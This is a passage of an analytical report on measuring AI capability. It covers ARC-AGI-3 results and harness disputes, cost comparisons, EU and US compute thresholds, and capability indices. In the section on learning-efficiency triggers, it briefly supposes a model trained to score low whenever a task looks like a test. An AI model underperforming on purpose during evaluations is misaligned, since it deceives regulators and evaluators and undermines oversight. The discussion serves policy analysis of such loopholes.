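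According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. Part of the dispute was whether it had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked some features. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness, which provides all the information needed and lets the model decide what to write down.

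Another reason ARC Prize distrusted harnesses was that a good score may reflect the intelligence of the people who built them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another. In May, when general models still scored under 1 percent on the official test, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had a reported score of 63.1 percent on the public games. Its weights kept changing as it moved from game to game, so it could build on earlier games. Developers can study the public games, so these scores are weak evidence of how well these systems would do on unfamiliar ones.

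That argument applies much less to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games and only give the model a better memory. Third parties can also add memory to a model. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95 percent with a harness that saves the move history in a file that the agent can consult.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticizes the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games both setups solved.

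The criticism of the comparison is correct, but the article's title goes too far. The model and the harness both made a large difference. In OpenAI's own test, Sol had the same two settings and scored only 38.3 percent, even though the games were easier. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

ARC Prize now publishes scores with both the standard harness and the adapters, and the choice between them can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by 2 with the adapters. The standard harness makes it easier to compare companies, but the adapters seem fairer for comparing machines with people, because people keep their memories between moves.

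### Practice on similar games

A player who has seen many similar games will need fewer actions in a new one. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by keeping the test games secret and making them unlike the public ones, but developers can generate thousands of games in the same general style and train a model on them. ARC Prize's policy is to discount gains from such training as far as it can, which is difficult when companies don't disclose their training data.

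The Decoder reported a test of this possibility for Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two rivals, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

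Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of that type, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, since a puzzle with familiar rules may not test novelty. Both could be right. A model that names the rules before its first move did not learn them by playing, so its low action count is weak evidence of how fast it learns.

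Unlike Chollet's formula, the ARC-AGI-3 score does not adjust for such prior knowledge, so it measures how little experience an agent needs in a new game, given everything it already knows. Astra's result is very strong evidence about that, but weaker evidence about how much Astra would have learned from the same moves without its training.

### What a game costs

Astra's run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize calculated a human cost of $12.78 per game attempted, based on $115 for a session of about nine games. By that comparison, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game.

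The human figure excludes the $5 bonus for each completed game and includes games people didn't finish. If people finish 42 percent of the games they attempt, as they did in the public set, each finished game costs about $30 in attendance fees plus the $5 bonus, which makes Astra about ten times as expensive. The gap would be even smaller for the private games if people finish fewer of them.

With the standard harness, Astra's run cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than with no reasoning effort ($49,791), probably because it wasted more turns without reasoning. ARC Prize writes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page that true intelligence means solving problems efficiently "with minimal resources". All twelve Astra runs cost more than the chart's $10,000 limit, with the least expensive at $17,332, yet ARC Prize calls the top two scores state of the art.

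ARC Prize pointed out that the human fee mostly pays for people's time and willingness to take part, so it also estimated what the brain's energy would cost as electricity. A 20-watt brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game.

Astra's $342 is about 510,000 times the brain's 0.067 cents, but this ratio doesn't measure anything useful. OpenAI's price has to help pay for chips, buildings, staff and research, and may include a profit, while the brain's figure covers only energy, priced as electricity. The ratio would describe energy use only if OpenAI spent the whole $342 on electricity at the same rate, which would buy 1,710 kilowatt-hours for one game.

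A comparison in joules would need different data. A person's energy use can be calculated from power and playing time. During a median attempt of 7.4 minutes, a 20-watt brain uses about 8,900 joules, or 2.5 watt-hours, and a 100-watt body uses 12.3 watt-hours. For Astra, OpenAI would have to publish how long its chips worked on each game and how much power they drew. Because a chip usually serves many customers at once, OpenAI would also have to publish the share of the chip's work that was for the game, then add the overhead for servers and cooling. Token counts could replace chip time if OpenAI published the energy per token. The energy used to train Astra would need a separate estimate.

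Some of these data exist for a smaller system. Frieder also entered the ARC-AGI-3 competition with the compressed language model from the grid-puzzle contest. His agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files so they don't lose them when the model's context fills up. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card.

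Nvidia rates that card at up to 600 watts, so the run used at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the computer. That is at most 98 watt-hours per game if the run covered 55 games, or 49 if it covered both private sets. These figures are four to eight times what a person's body uses in a median attempt, or 20 to 40 times what the brain uses. The ratios are far below 510,000, which suggests how misleading it is to compare a price with energy use. They also come from a different model with a lower score, so they can't be used as estimates of Astra's ratios.

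### Whether beating the test means AGI

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to think that we are now in the AGI era, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this was a claim about a period in history, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI".

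ARC-AGI-3 could not settle whether Astra was AGI under OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. An agent could learn new games quickly and still do poorly at a job such as accounting. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real jobs.

The test is much closer to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the median successful player. ARC Prize still says that Astra is not AGI, because the games are narrow, always respond to the same action in the same way and have fixed goals, whereas the real world is more complex and open-ended. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus called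 the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

This position is consistent, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the test covers only one kind of game. Failing the test showed that a system was not AGI, because people could learn these games and it couldn't. Passing removes that evidence but doesn't show that the system can learn to repair a boiler or run a school. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to pass with the standard harness. Astra hadn't done so, and neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 has since.

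ARC Prize's publicity made the inference to AGI look simpler than it is. When it announced its human data, it wrote that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", that "we do not yet have AGI", and that the data were "the receipt". A reader could reasonably expect AGI to have arrived once machines matched those data.

The definition also doesn't specify which resource "as efficiently" refers to. Astra is more efficient than people at these games when measured in actions but less efficient in dollars, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how it compares in joules. ARC Prize could have used cost as a reason to deny that Astra is AGI, given what it writes about minimal resources, but it relied only on the narrowness of the test.

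ARC Prize needs a rule for when to stop, because a definition that no test can ever show to be satisfied would be of little use. Chollet gave one in his 2024 post about o3, where he said that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, creating new tests is part of the method. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", but the standard stays the same when the tasks change, as long as ordinary people can do them.

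The next test may depart from that. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to measure what it calls the invention gap through tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes better versions of itself.

If ordinary people can do the new tasks within a session at the testing center, as they could in the first three tests, a system's failure will again reveal a human skill that machines lack. Such tasks could involve everyday invention, such as making up a game that other people enjoy or finding a new use for a tool. But if the tasks require ideas that only a few scientists ever have, most people would fail them too, and a system's failure would no longer show that it learns less well than a human.

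AI systems have already made discoveries at a level very few people reach. ARC Prize cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and attributes it to the same abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration. It would be odd to deny that such a system is generally intelligent because it fails at something hardly any human can do. ARC Prize can avoid this by testing ARC-AGI-4 on members of the public, as it did with ARC-AGI-3's games, and publishing how many succeed.

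## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and its American counterparts

ARC Prize can test a model only after its developer has trained it. Lawmakers wanted to identify the most powerful models earlier, so they chose training compute, which developers can estimate before training starts. The EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold.

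### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls under the stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models.

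Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

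A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can use the same notification to contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, by arguing that the model is an exception.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof for such an argument on the developer, who should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission regards them as managing systemic risk rather than showing that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

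Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and it tests far below the leading models. The company has a good case against the systemic-risk classification, because the Act's definition compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time. In 2023 the same model might have been among the leaders, which would have left the company with no case. The compute threshold has stayed fixed as the leading models have improved.

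The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### What Annex XIII lists

Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model:

| Point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
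| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens |
| (c) | Training compute, in FLOP or indicated by a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks without additional training, "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
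| (f) | Impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

Point (c) makes learning energy legally relevant, but only as a proxy for compute. At a trillion operations per joule, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 800 brains use in 20 years. The conversion is too rough to classify a model near the threshold. Suppose the Commission knows only that a training run used 1.5 million kilowatt-hours, as the run for the Olmo 3 base model did. That is enough energy for 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP at a trillion operations per joule and 1.1 × 10^25 at two trillion, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

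Point (e) of the Annex is the closest the Act comes to skill-acquisition efficiency. It lists the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, which measures existing skill, and adaptability, which concerns learning. But the Annex gives no unit for adaptability and no human standard, so a model that learns a task from ten examples and one that needs ten million could both count as adaptable. The European Commission does advise that a model's autonomy or use of tools, also listed in point (e), can be decisive for designation.

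According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission has made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but has moved systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting down its list. More detail on those two may therefore take a while.

### How the Commission counts training compute

The 2025 guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. For many language models, it can instead use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for every training token.

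Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would put it over, at 1.02 × 10^25. Repeated text counts every time it is used. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the calculation uses the full 10 trillion.

Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent.

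The exclusions let developers leave out the computation used to evaluate the model, to generate artificial data that they make public, or to train a larger "parent" model from which they distill a smaller one. Developers can also leave out research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Most of the experiments behind Olmo 3 would probably be excluded on that basis, even though development took most of that project's GPU-hours.

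This last exclusion will be hard to apply when AI systems do the research. Qiushi Engine, the system behind the leading BabyLM model, ran its experiments autonomously, so no human needed to learn from them. The automated search that produced Quill's design raises the same difficulty. A strict reading would count both the experiments and the search, although neither directly changed the final model's weights.

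The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, such a company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

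The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the EU AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. It did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 in the July 27, 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

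Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

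### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

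New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that applied to developers who had spent over $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
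| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | Over $500 million |
| Review | Commission must update the threshold when necessary | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027 | Annual reports from a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

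A company with $2 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train has extra duties in the EU but none under the two state laws. This gap matters in practice because Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations.

The revenue test spares startups an expense they may not be able to afford. A small company with unusually efficient training methods can also be exempt from the strictest duties on two grounds, its low compute use and its low revenue.

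### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If methods improve by a factor of g per year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C / g^t after t years. The time for a tenfold fall is therefore

t = 1 / log₁₀(g).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is about 6. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes 1/log₁₀(6) years, so a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^25 in a little over 15 months.

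Other studies estimated slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by another group led by Anson Ho, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI estimated a halving time of 16 months for image classification. The last column of the table applies each rate to the three years since December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

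| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | FLOP needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 in December 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, central | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, slow end | 1.8 | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7 | 4.4 years | 2.1 × 10^24 |

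At the sixfold rate, training a model as capable as those the EU had in mind in 2023 would now take less than half of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. The model could therefore escape even the basic rules unless someone noticed how capable it was. These rates are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the 2023 threshold is now too high by a factor of almost five.

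*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the largest training runs have meanwhile grown about fourfold a year. A threshold that rose at that rate from December 2023 would now be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14,000 times the 4.6 × 10^22 in the table. A law meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability needs the lower number, but the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the higher one, which would cover only the leading models.

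### More training or better learning

Regulators who use a compute threshold take more training compute as a sign of danger, but under an efficiency definition, a model that needs more compute to reach the same skill is less intelligent. Suppose two models score equally on every test, but Model A took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Model B, with methods six times as efficient, took 5 × 10^24. The EU presumes that A poses systemic risk and makes no presumption about B. If intelligence means skill divided by training compute, B is six times as intelligent as A.

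A compute threshold and an efficiency comparison each cover one of the two factors that produce skill, so the two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute", which is the same for A and B. A compute threshold works well when developers' methods are about equally good, because the model with more training will then usually be more capable. It is less reliable when methods differ, and by the sixfold estimate, methods a year apart differ as much as A's and B's. An efficiency comparison shows which developer has better methods.

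If danger depends only on what a model can do at release, A and B are equally dangerous. B may be more worrying in the longer term. Its developer could spend six times as much and build something far more capable, and competitors who learn its methods could reproduce B on a small budget.

But B's low training compute doesn't show that it will learn quickly after release. Petra II learned the card game from fewer hands than Petra because of its extra pretraining, so if the worry is that a released model might pick up a dangerous skill from a few examples, Petra II is the greater concern. In that case, more training and more danger go together, as the Act assumes.

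### The arguments for and against compute

Heim and Koessler's main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. Counting operations also takes little effort, and an outsider can check the count without seeing the model. By their figures, an Nvidia A100 chip can do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, 10,000 of these chips would need over ten weeks to reach 10^25, and a company that rents out that many chips will notice such a large training run. The expense also keeps most small developers below the threshold.

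Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will usually end up with a less capable model. Better methods weaken this link, but Heim and Koessler describe them as gradual progress rather than a way around the rules. This view was easier to accept in 2024. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a developer can match last year's models and stay under the threshold without trying to evade it.

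Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized the approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She noted that small models often outperform much larger ones, and that better data, fine-tuning, tools and extra computation at inference can improve a model with little or no additional training. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, forecast how well a model will predict text, but they forecast particular abilities much less reliably. Hooker also found little justification for the numbers governments had chosen. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures of risk.

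Later evidence supports much of this. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a better harness and no additional training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, acknowledges that pretraining compute correlates less with capability as developers rely more on reasoning at inference and on synthetic data. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a single compute threshold makes the law depend on one way of building AI.

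Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They argue that compute should only determine which models regulators examine, and other evidence should determine what developers have to do. This answers the objection that some high-compute models are harmless, because a regulator can examine them and impose no further requirements, but it leaves the objection about small, capable models, which the regulator may never see. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page sets a higher standard than "good enough to start with", stating that thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality" and of systemic risk.

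Compute use is also easier to check in principle than in practice. According to an open letter described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify their compute use. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates made by different methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips.

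### Lowering the threshold over time

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to divide the threshold each year by the estimated yearly gain, g. The Commission would choose a value for g from published research and announce the new threshold annually. Developers would still estimate their own compute before each training run.

The choice of g would greatly affect the threshold. Starting from 10^25, three annual cuts give 4.6 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate and 2.1 × 10^24 at the slowest rate in the table. The lower threshold would cover an example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters trained with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model that small can run on a phone. Regulators would then have to process notifications from many developers, most of whose models are far from the frontier.

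Heim and Koessler mention another reason for caution: society can adapt. If software companies have already fixed the flaws that a 2023 model could find, a model with the same ability but trained with less compute does less harm in 2026. A falling threshold makes most sense for dangers that adaptation doesn't reduce, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. Even then, the regulator would need evidence of how quickly the compute required for that ability is falling.

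A developer could evade a falling threshold by keeping its best methods secret. Suppose published research supports a g of 3, but one company's private methods are twice as efficient as its competitors'. The company can train a model just under the threshold that performs as well as a competitor's model trained with twice as much compute. Developers could also publish their synthetic data to avoid counting the compute used to generate it, although this would help their competitors.

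Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the pretraining compute. A company that improves someone else's model this way would stay far below the one-third threshold for modifications.

### Adding a learning-efficiency trigger

A regulator could instead test how quickly a finished model learns. Annex XIII already gives the Commission a legal basis for this, since it lists adaptability to new tasks among its criteria. An independent evaluator might write 50 secret tasks, measure how many examples or actions ordinary people need for each, and give the same tasks to the model. The stricter rules would apply if the model needed no more examples or actions than people did on most of the tasks.

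Such a trigger could cover an efficient model like B, which a compute threshold misses. It would also address a danger that ordinary pre-release tests can overlook. A model may lack information about a harmful procedure when evaluators test it, then learn the procedure later from a few pages in a prompt.

Evaluators can only run the test after training, or on unfinished versions during it, so developers couldn't know before training which rules would apply. The test would also be expensive, because it needs human baselines and new tasks once developers have seen the old ones. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Without a compute threshold, that unit would have to test every general-purpose model on the market.

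Some of the groundwork exists in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes testing models in four areas, including "Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction", to determine whether they are general-purpose. The results would describe how demanding a task a model can handle, but not how much experience it needs.

A learning test would also need a minimum level of breadth. EMPA matched people's learning efficiency on Atari-style games, but it does not need to be regulated as a systemic risk.

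A legal trigger based on test scores would give developers an incentive to score low, whereas ARC Prize's tests reward high scores. A developer could train its model to play badly whenever a task looks like a test. It could also insist that the model be tested with a harness that discards its reasoning between moves, and then sell the model with a better harness.

Using skill per unit of compute as the trigger would avoid the need for human baselines but create a stranger loophole. Suppose models A and B both score 60 on a test, and the trigger is 10 points per 10^24 FLOP. A gets 2 points per 10^24 FLOP and B gets 12, so the rule covers only B. B's developer could then escape the rule by running another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of useless training, which would lower B's efficiency to about 8.6 points per 10^24 FLOP and still keep its total compute under the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold.

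Together, the two triggers still catch every model that scores above 100, because a model that uses less than 10^25 FLOP and gains fewer than 10 points per 10^24 FLOP must score below 100. But a regulator who wants to catch those models can set a limit of 100 points instead, without needing to know their compute.

### Using compute only as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose two stages of regulation. Before training, a developer estimates how much compute the training will use and notifies the regulator if it will exceed the threshold. The company that supplies the chips can confirm how many hours they ran. After training and before release, evaluators test what the model can do, and the results determine which duties apply. Regulators can require some precautions from the start and drop them if they prove unnecessary.

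The AI Act already works partly as a filter, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The main difference is that crossing 10^25 FLOP brings all the stricter duties at once, whereas under a pure filter it would bring only notification, testing and perhaps security measures.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow. Even a unit of 36 people could examine that many models closely. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) similarly recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety tests for models that reach a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

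For the second stage, a study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from existing benchmarks, such as science and programming tests, and comparing the total with a reference model's. These benchmarks mostly test what a model already knows. Evaluators could add the test of learning from secret tasks at this stage, when they would need to run it on only a few models.

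Developers probably can't rely on keeping a powerful model in-house to avoid the EU AI Act's compute threshold. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models even if their developers never release them publicly.

Distillation is a more promising way to evade the threshold. Suppose a company has a 500-billion-parameter parent model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The parent generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The company then trains a 100-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold because the Commission's guidelines exclude the parent's own training.

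The Commission could still designate the student if its abilities or number of users attracted attention after release, but by then it would be too late to restrict a model whose weights anyone can download. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million in compute. A filter could require developers to notify the regulator whenever the parent exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student uses. Developers would need no new measurements to comply, since they know which model they used as the parent.

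## What capability evaluations measure, and what counting learning costs would change

A regulator that uses training compute only to decide which models to examine still needs a way to measure what those models can do. AI companies have the same problem when they discuss "pacing", which means slowing development until safety research catches up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it would make a poor limit on its own.

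Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the evidence, which compares OpenAI's own loss figures with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
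| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on how far developers could lower a model's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, but would have to make a worse product or lie to look worse on a broad set of capability tests. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

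He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these measures, including loss, accounts for how much data or energy the model used to learn. Two models with a loss of 0.902 score the same even if one was trained on ten times as much text.

### Benchmark scores and working time

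The capability score Kaplan has in mind is something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates it from a model's scores on at least four benchmarks, which have to be between 0 and 1. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, that together best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model that is excellent in one specialty may get a low value on it.

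The index can show progress that loss does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Epoch AI gives them index values of 126 and 153. But the index is calculated only from benchmark scores, so two models with the same scores get the same value, even if one needed a hundred times as much data and compute. Even a benchmark that rewards fast learning, as the ARC tests do, would count as just one score among many.

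METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found that those abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

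The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, and they exclude what the human and the model learned beforehand. If an engineer with ten years of experience repairs a database in four hours, the repair counts as a four-hour task, which includes neither the engineer's ten years nor the model's pretraining.

Some learning happens during long tasks. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to repair unfamiliar software and spends six of them working out how it is organized. A model that completes the same repair gets the same credit whether it worked that out during the task or had already seen the software in pretraining.

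### Why training compute has become a poor guide

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post on the disclosure, reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

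Published estimates allow a rough check of whether methods have "dominated". Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used frontier models' scores to separate the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software, and it is the source of the sixfold yearly gain from better methods. Multiplying that gain by Heim and Koessler's fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs gives a 24-fold yearly increase in effective compute. Better methods account for 56 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, a narrow majority. The share would be higher at a company whose training runs had grown more slowly, as Anthropic's may have.

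Methods and compute can't be cleanly separated, however. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help only in large training runs. In Davidson's made-up example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company that could afford only the smaller run would conclude that the method was nearly useless.

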